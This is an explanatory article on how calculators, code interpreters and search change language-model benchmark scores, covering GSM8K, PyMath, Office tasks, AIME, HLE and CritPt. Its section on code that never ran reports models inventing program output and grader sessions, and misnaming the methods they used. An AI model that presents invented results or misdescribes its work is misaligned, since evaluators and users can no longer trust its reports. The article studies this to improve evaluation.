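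### A calculator that gives away the answer

In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer to the whole problem, whatever the model entered. With this "oracle" calculator, GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24%, better than with the ordinary calculator but 8.48 points below its score with plain reasoning.

One likely reason is that the oracle's output doesn't match the calculation the model entered. If the model enters 48 ÷ 2 to find Natalia's sales in May and gets 72 instead of 24, it may add the 48 from April and answer 120. The results fit this explanation. With the oracle, GPT-4.1-mini scored lowest (76.4%) on the versions that restate the facts, where it made more than two calls per question. On the other versions, it made about 1.2 calls per question and scored 82.6 to 85.4%.

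The two Qwen models gained far more. Qwen3-4B rose from 52.08% to 89.20% and Qwen3-32B from 75.76% to 93.40%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computation was the main bottleneck. But an ordinary calculator already gives the correct result for whatever expression the model enters, so much of the extra gain must come from correcting expressions that were wrong or incomplete. The oracle repairs both badly framed and mistyped calculations, so it can't distinguish between these errors.

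### Why correct results added so little

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the calculator helped on questions the model could already solve. GPT-4.1-mini answered 780 questions correctly with the working calculator but not with the dummy. It had solved 744 of these (95.4%) in words, so the calculator added only 36 new correct answers.

This number would be high for almost any selection of the questions, because plain reasoning solved 90.7% of them overall. The measure is more informative when the overlap is low. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several passages, the tools included a search function as well as a calculator. Plain reasoning solved 87.1% of those questions overall, but only 32 of the 57 that the model failed in the dummy condition and solved with working tools. The tools supplied something the model often lacked on these questions, and GPT-4.1-mini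 scored only 0.62 points lower on HotPotQA with tools than without.

### Would a stronger model with Python lose as much?

Probably not on problems like these. Two of the three models are fairly small, and GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from an older generation. They also had only a calculator, whereas a Python interpreter would have let them put a whole solution into one program. Models make few arithmetic errors on GSM8K that a calculator could correct.

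The calculator may have hurt performance partly by displacing the chain of thought, a problem that could affect other tests. The plain-reasoning prompt required the model to write its working before its answer. The calculator prompt required a final reply that gave the answer before the explanation, so any reasoning in that explanation came too late to help.

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy, and their results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, support this. They trained a classifier to judge when the model was about to answer too early and to make it calculate again. On a held-out half of the problems, this raised the model's score from 50.64% to 69.12%, or to 74.88% when the follow-up prompt also made it explain its plan in words before the next call. The same remedies closed only about 5% of the gap for GPT-4.1-mini, so too little reasoning and too few repeat calculations can't fully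 explain the gap.

*The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models and found that requiring structured output also made most open-weight models reason less accurately. They recovered most of the lost accuracy when they could reason freely first and format the answer afterwards. Recent closed models lost little or no accuracy.

Whether a model is strong enough to handle an output format without losing points depends on the task. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the same format lowered a Claude Haiku model's score by 36 points but didn't lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's. On harder problems from a mathematics competition, even Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a frontier model's score will be unaffected, particularly on a test hard enough to be useful.

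Access to tools can also shorten the reasoning of larger models, even when no strict format is required. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports that it cut the reasoning text of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 31% and lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 4.13 points. GPT-OSS-20B wrote almost as much as it did without tools and gained 3.96 points. An average over both models would show almost no change in accuracy.

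### One missing default value

When a model writes a whole program, a small rule about its form can still cost a lot. Ran and colleagues required an answer to each atmospheric-science problem as a Python function called `solve`. The function had to include every number from the question as a default value, because the harness would call it without supplying any. In simplified form, a function for an average speed might look like this:

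```
def solve(distance=120, hours=2):
    return distance / hours
```

If the model leaves out `=120` and `=2`, the formula is still correct, but Python stops with an error because the variables have no values.

Ran and colleagues compared two prompts that both stated this rule. One let the model reason in words before writing the function, and the other asked for code only. Qwen-3.5-9B scored 63.4% with the first and 52.7% with the second. The number of problems for which it never produced a working program rose from 2 to 37 per run, although the harness showed the model each error and allowed up to five attempts. In one of these problems, about how long a tornado takes to spin up, all the physics was right and the function would have returned the correct answer, 23.03 minutes.

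Missing defaults seem to explain only part of the drop, although Ran and colleagues attribute all of it to them. The 35 extra unusable programs, out of 436 problems, account for at most 8 points, because the model would have got some of those problems wrong anyway. The ban on reasoning in words may account for much of the rest. The prompt changed the scores of three stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, by less than 2 points each.

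A model that fails to meet a code requirement would not necessarily have solved the problem without it. Among the failures of two climate-focused language models, 53% of ClimateGPT-70B's and 70% of ClimateGPT-13B's produced no usable program. Yet the models still solved only 4.1% and 3.7% of the problems, respectively, when they could answer in prose.

### Output from code that never ran

A language model can write something that looks like a program's output without running any program. An evaluator who accepts that text as real output will wrongly record that the model used a tool.

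Ran and colleagues searched their models' responses for claims to have run code, and two experts confirmed ten cases in which the claim was false. Eight came from the ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none in frontier models, but the search covered only certain wordings and excluded chains of thought, so it gives a minimum count rather than a rate.

In one case, ClimateGPT-70B wrote a correct function, then invented a session in which a nonexistent grading program approved the answer 1,500,000. The function returned the right answer, 0.000005, and the model got credit because the harness ran the function and ignored the session. Qwen-3.6-27B listed nine results as its code's output, but they diverged from the real output at the seventh digit.

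The opposite mistake, crediting a model with running code when it ran none, is harder to catch. Ran and colleagues re-examined the older atmospheric benchmark, whose "code" condition told models to execute Python, and found that no code had run. On a question about water soaking into soil, one model reported an output of 3.87 for the first value, which matched the correct option, but its code contained a reversed formula and would have given about 4.63. The benchmark marked the answer correct, so an evaluator would have counted it as a success with code.

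Ordinary users encounter this behaviour too. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found conversations in which a model that could not run code presented invented output as real. Some users noticed and objected, while others did not challenge it.

Frontier models can misdescribe their work in a milder way. One problem in Ran and colleagues' test is to calculate how far downwind people can smell a chemical from a chimney, using a set of coefficients named after Turner. In 23 prose answers, models used Briggs's coefficients instead, and 21 of those answers called them Turner's. GPT-5.5 was among the models that did this. To find out which method a model used, an evaluator has to read the equations or the code rather than rely on the model's description of them.

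### Broken rules, crashes and wrong results

A single accuracy figure for a test with code combines how often the model produces a program that runs and how often such a program is right:

accuracy = (share of answers that run) × (accuracy among those that run)

Nath and colleagues counted failures to produce runnable code separately from wrong answers. Some of their five models were accurate whenever their code ran but often failed to produce code that ran, so improving those models' mathematics would do little to raise their scores.

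How a failure is categorized depends on the rules. Nath and colleagues allowed no text outside the code and no imported libraries, so a program that loaded Python's standard mathematics library would count as a rule violation even if it worked. They suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly failed by breaking rules, often had correct or nearly correct reasoning. The violation counts can't confirm this, but an evaluator could test it by removing the surrounding text, allowing imports and running the rejected programs.

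Their no-tools condition has a similar complication, because it allowed the model to write only a final answer, with no working. Models that did badly without tools and well with code may have benefited as much from having space to write out their steps as from having the code run.

### How rerunning code changes the apparent cause

As in CausalVerify, crashes hide a program's other faults. In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 practical tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint from a Chinese national exam. Software marked the finished documents against 7,118 criteria, such as whether a title had the right font. In one setting, the model wrote a single Python program and could not run or correct it. In the other, a coding agent could run its code, read the errors and try again for up to an hour.

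The researchers then sorted the lost marks by cause for Claude Opus 4.7 with a single program and for OpenAI's Codex agent, which uses GPT-5.5. The table gives the weighted loss from each cause and its share of each system's total.

| Cause | Claude Opus 4.7, single program | Codex, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Program failed to run | 1,494.5 (51.8%) | 118.4 (7.9%) |
| Right operation, wrong detail | 859.5 (29.8%) | 1,336.8 (89.7%) |
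| Operation missing or misunderstood | 500.9 (17.3%) | 35.2 (2.4%) |
| Other | 32.8 (1.1%) | – |

An evaluator would conclude from the first column that the main problem was code that didn't run, and from the second that it was not knowing details such as the exact name of a built-in style or the code for an animation. Codex lost more marks to wrong details even though it lost far fewer marks in total. Errors such as a wrong shade of blue show up only when the program runs, so fixing a crash exposes them.

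The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rerunning code. The two columns come from different models, and Codex could also control the Office programs directly, which the single program could not. Lv and colleagues also assigned labels differently for the two models. For Claude, they looked for signs in the code that the model had attempted an operation, while for Codex they relied mainly on the finished document. They warn that this may overstate the share of wrong details for Codex. The fall in misunderstood operations from 17.3% to 2.4% is therefore weak evidence that Codex understood the tasks better.

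Comparing each model with itself is fairer, though the difference in tools remains.

| Model | Setting | Programs that ran (%) | Score (%) | Score divided by share that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Single program | 56.8 | 36.2 | 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 99.0 | 68.8 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single program | 61.5 | 36.6 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 98.0 | 53.0 | 54 |

The last column only roughly measures the quality of the programs that ran, because it gives a crashed program a score of zero. It hardly rises for GPT-5.5 and falls for Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because the tasks on which programs had crashed were harder. Most of the improvement seems to have come from getting programs to run. The single-program scores would have badly understated what these models could do.

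Repeated attempts can also make results worse. Codex scored lower than GPT-5.5's single program on 23 of the 200 tasks, sometimes because a later change damaged a document that had been correct.

### Controls for interface failures

A dummy tool shows how much a tool-calling interface hurts performance when it offers no benefit, but its instructions have to leave the model a way to answer. A fairer version of Zhang and colleagues' stub would return a message that no result is available and let the model do the arithmetic itself. Koplow and colleagues did something similar when they told models that code execution was no longer available. An evaluator could also offer a working tool that is useless for the task, such as a clock, which would keep the calling rules in place without misleading the model about what the tool can do. Adding a condition with the tool's output format but no tool would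 show whether the format alone hurts performance.

For each task, the harness should record whether the model called the tool, whether the call followed the rules, whether the code ran, what it returned, and whether the final answer agrees with that output. The last check catches results the model miscopied, and the log of calls reveals results it invented. These records are most useful when compared with the same model's results without the tool, because the comparison shows which failures occur only with the tool.

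Even paired results need careful interpretation when the model decides which tools to call. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images, measures the gain over the no-tools condition separately for questions where the agent called a particular tool and questions where it didn't. If the two gains are about equal, that tool probably didn't cause the improvement by itself. The comparison can't prove that a tool helped, because the agent chose when to use it and had other tools available on the same questions.

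Letting a model repair its code removes many interface failures, as long as the feedback concerns only the code. Ran and colleagues returned the error message when a program crashed or gave no readable answer, but never told a model that a readable number was wrong. A model told this could use its extra attempts to rethink how it framed the problem, which would hide the failures the test was meant to find. Scoring both the first working version and the last would show which repairs made the answer worse. Any task without a working program after the final attempt should stay unclassified.

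## Competition mathematics with a code interpreter

Mathematics competitions often ask for a short answer, such as a number or a set of numbers, but problem setters want to test whether a solver can find the argument behind it. A model with a code interpreter can sometimes find the answer without the argument by trying every case.

### Six consecutive integers

One competition problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that splits into three pairs so that two of the pairs' products add up to the third. The set from 1 to 6 works, because 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5. A short program can look for the others:

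```
from itertools import permutations
for n in range(1, 1001):
    if any(a*b + c*d == e*f
           for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n + 6))):
        print(n)
```

The program prints 1, 2 and 6, the smallest numbers in the three sets that work. This is the correct answer, but the program only checks sets that start at 1,000 or below, so it can't rule out one that starts higher.

A few lines of algebra close the gap. If the smallest number is *n*, no pair has a product larger than (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5), which is *n*² + 9*n* + 20. The other two products add up to at least *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), which is 2*n*² + 6*n* + 2. The two sides can be equal only if:

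2*n*² + 6*n* + 2 ≤ *n*² + 9*n* + 20

This simplifies to (*n* − 6)(*n* + 3) ≤ 0, so *n* can't be larger than 6. That leaves six sets to check, by hand or with a program.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) reproduces a solution to this problem by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an interpreter. The model began with algebra, but considered only the case where the product of the two largest numbers is the total. This gave three equations and one set, the numbers 6 to 11. The full problem has 45 equations, because six numbers form three pairs in 15 ways and any of the three products can be the total. Gemini then wrote a script that found the other two sets, and concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

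Without the script, Gemini would probably have answered with one set instead of three. It solved its three equations correctly, but it had overlooked 42 others and had no argument for where to stop searching. The script made up for the missing equations but not the missing argument, and the correct answer gave no sign of that gap. An evaluator comparing the results with and without the script would count this as a problem solved by using the interpreter, and would wrongly attribute the original failure to arithmetic.

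### Tool-induced myopia

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this pattern tool-induced myopia: access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. The model may search instead of proving, skip steps, or treat a check of some cases as proof for all of them. The term doesn't cover using code for an exact calculation within a complete derivation.

In another of their examples, the missing argument is even shorter. A "lame king" moves like a chess king but can't move to another square in the same column. The task is to find the largest number of squares it can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating one, starting in the top-left corner. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the correct answer, 43, and mentioned a computer search as one way to find such a path. To show that 43 is the maximum, it wrote an inequality that puts no upper limit on the path's length, then asserted the result without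 proving it.

Yet o4-mini had already written down the fact it needed, that every move goes to a neighbouring column. The king therefore alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 squares, so the path can include at most 22 squares from the odd columns and at most 43 in total.

To study this behaviour, the researchers built PyMath, a set of problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 judged 3,472 competition problems on both points and selected 1,679. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 40 problems, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's selections in the sample, so perhaps a quarter of PyMath doesn't fit the description. This matters because solving a problem by search isn't a shortcut if Python alone is enough to solve it.

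### Seven models and four measures

Seven models attempted 1,000 of the problems with and without their providers' code interpreters. With the interpreter, they could decide for themselves whether to run code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer.
- Win rate compares a model's two solutions to the same problem. GPT-5 scores the errors in each from 0 to 5 for logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra, and the solution with the lower average wins.
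- Miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution leaves out, again according to GPT-5.
- Step score comes from a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematical reasoning, which looks for faulty steps.

The last three cover only problems the model answered correctly. Each cell below gives the percentage without the interpreter, then with it. A lower miss rate is better.

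| Model | Accuracy | Win rate | Miss rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 58.6 / 41.4 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 93.0 / 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 54.4 / 45.6 | 48.1 / 49.9 | 88.6 / 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 49.0 / 50.9 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 73.6 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 56.0 / 44.0 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 57.5 / 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 52.7 / 47.3 | 54.2 / 56.6 | 65.0 / 68.5 |
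| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 54.6 / 45.4 | 40.2 / 40.9 | 81.5 / 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 77.9 / 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 / 43.3 | 52.4 / 47.6 | 46.2 / 48.8 | 76.7 / 71.1 |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the seven rows above it. The paper gives slightly lower no-tools averages for accuracy (37.6%) and miss rate (45.9%).

With the interpreter, average accuracy rose by 5.5 points, but all three measures of reasoning got worse. More than four-fifths of the accuracy gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell slightly.

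GPT-5 also labelled the types of error in the solutions. With the interpreter, algebra and arithmetic errors became less common. But for nearly every model, logical errors, unsupported assumptions and wrong strategies became more common, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

### What "up to 41.5%" means

According to the abstract, models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often" when the judge compares their reasoning. This is a relative figure from GPT-4.1-mini, whose no-tools solutions won 58.6% of the comparisons and lost 41.4%, a ratio of about 1.415. The difference is 17.2 percentage points for this model and averages only 4.8 points across the seven models. *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary by the researchers' own lab, Megagon Labs, shortens the claim to say that models without tools outperform the others "by up to 41.5%", which is easy to mistake for a gap in scores.

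For Claude Opus 4, the same division gives about 1.419 in favour of the interpreter, the largest ratio in the table. The judge preferred this model's reasoning with the tool, and slightly preferred o4-mini's with it too. These two models gained the most accuracy, so the win rates don't support a general trade-off between correct answers and good reasoning. However, both models did worse on the other two measures, and Claude Opus 4's step score fell by 20 points, more than any other model's.

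Some of the differences could be due to chance. If the judge compared only problems that a model had solved both ways, GPT-4.1's win rate is based on at most 246 problems and has a margin of error of at least 6 points. Its no-tools solutions won 54.4% of the time, which isn't clearly different from half. By the same rough calculation, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 reasoned better without the interpreter, Claude Opus 4 reasoned better with it, and the other four results don't clearly favor either condition.

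### A model as the judge

GPT-5 selected the problems, judged the solutions and was one of the seven models tested. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Benchmarks* that model judges can favour their own work and distort results in other systematic ways. Favouritism is less of a concern here than a preference for one style of solution, because both solutions in each comparison come from the same model. For example, a judge that looks for unjustified leaps might mark down a sentence like "the program found no other solutions", even if the program had covered every case.

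The other measures have weaknesses too. Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini had a step score of 93.0% and GPT-5 had 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues explain that models trained to score steps are unreliable on the long solutions that stronger models write. The miss rate, which is the share of reference steps a solution leaves out, can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route. It was already 46% without the interpreter and rose by less than 3 percentage points with it.

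Two of the researchers also read 70 solutions, ten from each model, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. They chose from solutions with correct answers where the judge had preferred the no-tools version and the step scorer had flagged errors, taking the ones with the most missing steps. Because they deliberately picked suspicious cases, the 54.3% doesn't measure how common the problem is overall. Nearly half of even these solutions didn't have it.

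### Why comparing only correct answers can mislead

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured reasoning only on correctly answered problems to separate how a model reasons from whether it succeeds, but this also changes which problems they compare. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) studied the effect of such a restriction using arithmetic tasks without tools. Pan and Pan changed one intermediate value in each task and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should.

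Let *A* be 1 if the answer changed correctly and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be 1 if the model had solved the original task and 0 otherwise. The average of *A* over the solved tasks is E[*AC*]/P(*C* = 1). Subtracting the average over all tasks gives:

E[*A* | *C* = 1] − E[*A*] = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *C*), is positive if the tasks a model solves tend to be the ones where it responds correctly to the change, and the restricted average is then higher than the average for all tasks. For GLM-5.3, the restricted average was 58.1%, compared with 50.7% for all tasks. The gap was also positive for three other models, but two of those gaps were small enough to be due to chance. About 43% of GLM-5.3's gap was associated with the number of operations in a task, and the rest is unexplained.

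Pan and Pan measured a different aspect of reasoning, but their equation holds for any score. The restriction matters for PyMath because models solve more problems with the interpreter. For example, o4-mini solved 45.1% without it and 64.4% with it. If the covariance were the same in both conditions, the restriction would inflate a reasoning score 1.43 times as much without the interpreter as with it. The interpreter could then appear to harm reasoning when it had no effect.

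Solving additional, harder problems could similarly explain o4-mini's higher miss rate, without any change in its reasoning on the problems it solved before. Suppose that with the interpreter it solved the same 451 problems, with the same 45.5% of steps missing, and another 193 that were harder. If it left out 52.5% of the steps on those 193, its overall miss rate would be 47.6%, the published figure.

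The win rate avoids this difficulty by comparing two solutions to the same problem. But if both solutions must be correct, it excludes every problem the model could solve only with the interpreter. A search is most likely to have replaced an argument on those problems, so the win rate could understate tool-induced myopia. Reporting results separately for problems solved both ways and problems solved only with the interpreter would help with both difficulties.

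### How often the models ran code

Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. Models that reason at length before answering used the interpreter much more than the other models did. The other models often solved problems without it, even though the researchers had chosen problems where code should help. In those cases, comparing results with and without the interpreter means comparing two attempts without code that differ only in whether the model was offered the tool.

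Giving a model access to a code interpreter can affect its accuracy even when it rarely runs code. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on hard competition problems. Its accuracy was 66.0% without tools and 58.0% when it could run Python, although it made almost no tool calls. A lower score with an interpreter therefore doesn't show that running code caused the drop.

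Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that the more often a model called the interpreter, the weaker its reasoning was. They take this as a sign that heavy tool use makes the myopia worse. But models tend to run code on harder problems, as they did in E-Bench, so difficulty might explain both the frequent calls and the weaker reasoning. An evaluator could separate these explanations by randomly assigning different limits on calls. The length and complexity of the code had no clear relationship with the miss rate, so writing complicated programs doesn't seem to cause the misses.

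The researchers then told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its output "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions in 52.7% of comparisons with those the model wrote using the interpreter without this instruction. The paper describes this as a rise from 45.6%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the earlier one comes from comparisons with no-tools solutions. Accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% that GPT-4.1 scored without tools. We would expect this drop if the interpreter had helped mainly through search, although a difference of 19 problems in 1,000 could also be due to chance.

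### When a search is a legitimate solution

There is a good case that valid computation is an acceptable way to solve a problem. In the problem about six integers, a program could solve all 45 equations exactly instead of trying values of *n*. Each equation is quadratic and has at most two solutions, so the program would find every possible set, however large its numbers. That would be a complete proof, and the model would have done the important part by reducing the problem to 45 equations. Mathematicians accept proofs of this kind, such as the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a computer to check its cases.

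Code can also help a model find an argument. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that exploring a problem and testing ideas in code gives models strategies that would take far too much text to carry out in words. Cheng and colleagues show that much depends on when the model runs the code. In one problem, their Qwen3 model counted patterns by averaging over symmetries and got 75.625, although the count must be a whole number. It then wrote a single program that repeated its wrong assumptions and dropped the fraction, and it answered 75. A version they trained to run code throughout its reasoning checked the intermediate results and reached the correct answer, 88.

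Dekoninck and colleagues defend tool use on grounds of construct validity. They run MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. They have retired its competition problems because these had become too easy for models, and its newer questions come from research papers. Since August 2026, they have let models use Python and the mathematics software SageMath on final-answer questions because people use models that way in real mathematical work. They acknowledge that these questions don't test whether a model can write a complete proof, so they test formal proofs separately. In the August edition, GPT-6.1 Sol explicitly presented all its wrong final answers as guesses, which at least made clear that an argument was missing.

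The objection to search is strongest when a test is said to measure proof but marks only the answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that such tests can give full marks for an invalid argument. Some test makers choose answers that are hard to guess, but a program may still find them easily. *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad combinatorics, does better on some of its problems by requiring both a proof and a concrete construction, and checking the construction with a program.

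An evaluator who wants to keep a final-answer test could add a condition with a calculator that can't run loops. If a model solves a problem with Python but not with the calculator, and the transcripts show no trouble calling the calculator, Python probably helped with more than arithmetic.

### How many rounds of code to allow

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats search as part of the skill being measured. It has 329 problems, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model must produce an arrangement that meets all the conditions or answer that none exists. The model's Python environment includes solvers, programs that search systematically for such arrangements, but 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's code calls used brute-force loops.

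A valid arrangement fully answers the question, however the model found it. But 101 of the problems have no solution, and for those the software checks only whether the model reported that none exists. A model can therefore be marked correct after an incomplete search, much as Gemini stopped looking for more sets of integers.

The models could use tools for up to eight rounds. Pati and colleagues then used the recorded runs to count how many correct answers the models had submitted within smaller limits. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for five of the twelve models.

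| Model | No tools | Within 2 rounds | Within 4 rounds | Within 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 41.0 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 30.4 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 18.2 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 6.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 28.0 | 45.3 | 66.6 |

Cutting the limit from eight rounds to four lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 37 points and GPT-5.5's by 18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Grok 4.20 with eight rounds but trailed it by 12 points with four. Three of the five models scored lower with four rounds than without tools, so an evaluator using that limit might have concluded that the interpreter made them worse.

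These figures exaggerate the effect of a real four-round limit. The models didn't know how many rounds they had, and submitting an answer usually took a round of its own. A model that knew it had only four would probably explore less and submit sooner. Pati and colleagues therefore describe the scores for smaller limits as lower bounds.

The no-tools condition also limited each answer to 16,384 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 189 problems without tools, and on 128 of them it reached this limit. Those 128 failures don't show whether the model had framed the problem badly or would have made a mistake in the calculation. Part of its 35-point gain with tools may have come from replacing long written searches with short programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52 points, but Pati and colleagues had given it no extra allowance for reasoning before it answered. They suggest that tool calls and written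 reasoning can partly replace each other.

Allowing more tool rounds doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. On an easier set of 266 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 82.7% without tools to 71.8% with up to eight rounds. To measure how much an interpreter helps, an evaluator would need to test each model at several limits on both tool rounds and written reasoning, and tell the model those limits in advance.

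## Published benchmark scores with and without tools

Model announcements often give two scores for the same benchmark, one labelled "no tools" and one "with tools". The "with tools" run often also had web search, a much larger allowance of text, or different software around the model, so the difference between the scores may not show the share of questions that the model understood but miscalculated.

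### AIME with Python

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students. It has two 15-question papers a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI published scores on the 30 questions from 2025, with and without a Python interpreter, when it announced o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Model | No tools (%) | With Python (%) |
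|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| o4-mini | 92.7 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 99.6 |

OpenAI warned in April against comparing the scores with Python to those of models without tools. Such a comparison would put o4-mini with Python 4.9 points ahead of GPT-5 without it, although in OpenAI's own figures GPT-5 scored slightly higher when both models had Python and when neither did.

The gains are also small, since 6.8 points for o4-mini is about two questions out of 30. With Python, all three models scored so close to full marks that the test could hardly separate them, and GPT-5's lead over o3 shrank from 5.7 points to 1.2. The gains don't measure arithmetic slips alone, because the answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and a program can sometimes find one by exhaustive search.

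### Humanity's Last Exam: code and search in one score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions, some with images, from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Many of the questions depend on specialist knowledge, so a model with web search can score higher by finding facts as well as by calculating correctly.

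*Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic has since replaced, reports scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The 7.9-point difference is a net gain of about 200 questions, too many to attribute to chance. With tools, the model could search the web, open pages, run code, and write programs that called its other tools. The software also condensed the model's working every 50,000 tokens, which let it continue for up to 3 million tokens in total. The gain could therefore have come from looking up facts, calculating with code, working for longer, or a combination of these.

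Searching the web can also lead a model to an answer posted online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE, had Claude Opus 4.6 check all transcripts for answers taken from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Any copied answers the check missed would make the gain too large. But marking a copied answer wrong can make the gain too small, because the model might have solved that question without looking it up.

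To separate code from search, an evaluator needs four conditions. The scores below are invented.

| | No search (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 50 | 57 |
| Code | 53 | 58 |

Here code adds 3 points when the model can't search and 1 point when it can. The model can answer some questions with either tool, for example by calculating a value or looking it up. If a laboratory published only the scores of 50 and 58, readers couldn't tell how much of the 8-point gain came from code.

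Some announcements give only the score with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists HLE scores "w/ tools" of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.6% for Claude Opus 5, but no scores without tools for these models. Comparing these figures with scores obtained without tools can mislead. Mythos Preview's 56.8% without tools is close to GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% with them, but when both used tools, Mythos Preview was 7.5 points ahead.

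The same announcement labels a test of finding items on a computer screen "no tools", but does not label GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI also reports each model's highest score across all reasoning settings. If several settings are about equally good, picking the best result raises the score slightly by chance. The two scores in a comparison can also come from different amounts of reasoning.

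Evaluators disagree about whether leaderboards should allow tools. Zoom created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because it thinks other leaderboards confuse people about which system is best by excluding tools. Separate leaderboards keep scores with and without tools apart, but they show how much the tools contributed only if the same models appear on both.

### CritPt and the practice of independent evaluators

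Zhu, Tian and colleagues introduced CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems written by physicists, in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025). They reported that GPT-5 solved under 6% of about 70 problems without tools and around 10% with coding tools. These scores measure the effect of code better than the HLE scores do, because they don't depend on finding facts online. But the gain is only three or four problems.

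Some CritPt answers are Python functions, which a grader has to run to check. On those problems, a computer does the final calculation even in the no-tools condition, but only a model with an interpreter can use the result to correct its code before answering.

*Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now handles tools. According to its methodology table, six of the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index allow tools, including CritPt, and these six account for 70% of the index. The other three, including HLE, don't allow them. Each test is run only with tools or only without them, so the scores can be compared across models but don't show how much tools changed them.

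The company now uses newer versions of both benchmarks and lists the originals, along with AIME 2025, as legacy tests. For CritPt, it runs a hard subset of 40 problems five times each, so a problem that a model always solves is worth 2.5 points. Its version of HLE has 1,000 questions, split equally between reasoning and knowledge. That split could help to separate the effects of search and code, since an evaluator would expect search to raise scores mainly on the knowledge half and code mainly on the reasoning half.

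Developers sometimes describe HLE and CritPt as if they measured one ability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), about a family of open models, identifies "expert-level scientific reasoning" as the largest model's main gap and cites both benchmarks. Under Artificial Analysis's rules, a low HLE score could reflect a missing fact or an arithmetic slip, while a low CritPt score could come from trouble using the tools.

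### Scores that come from more than one model

More than one model may answer the questions in a single test. Anthropic's safety filters can redirect a question from Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly scientific questions from tests including HLE.

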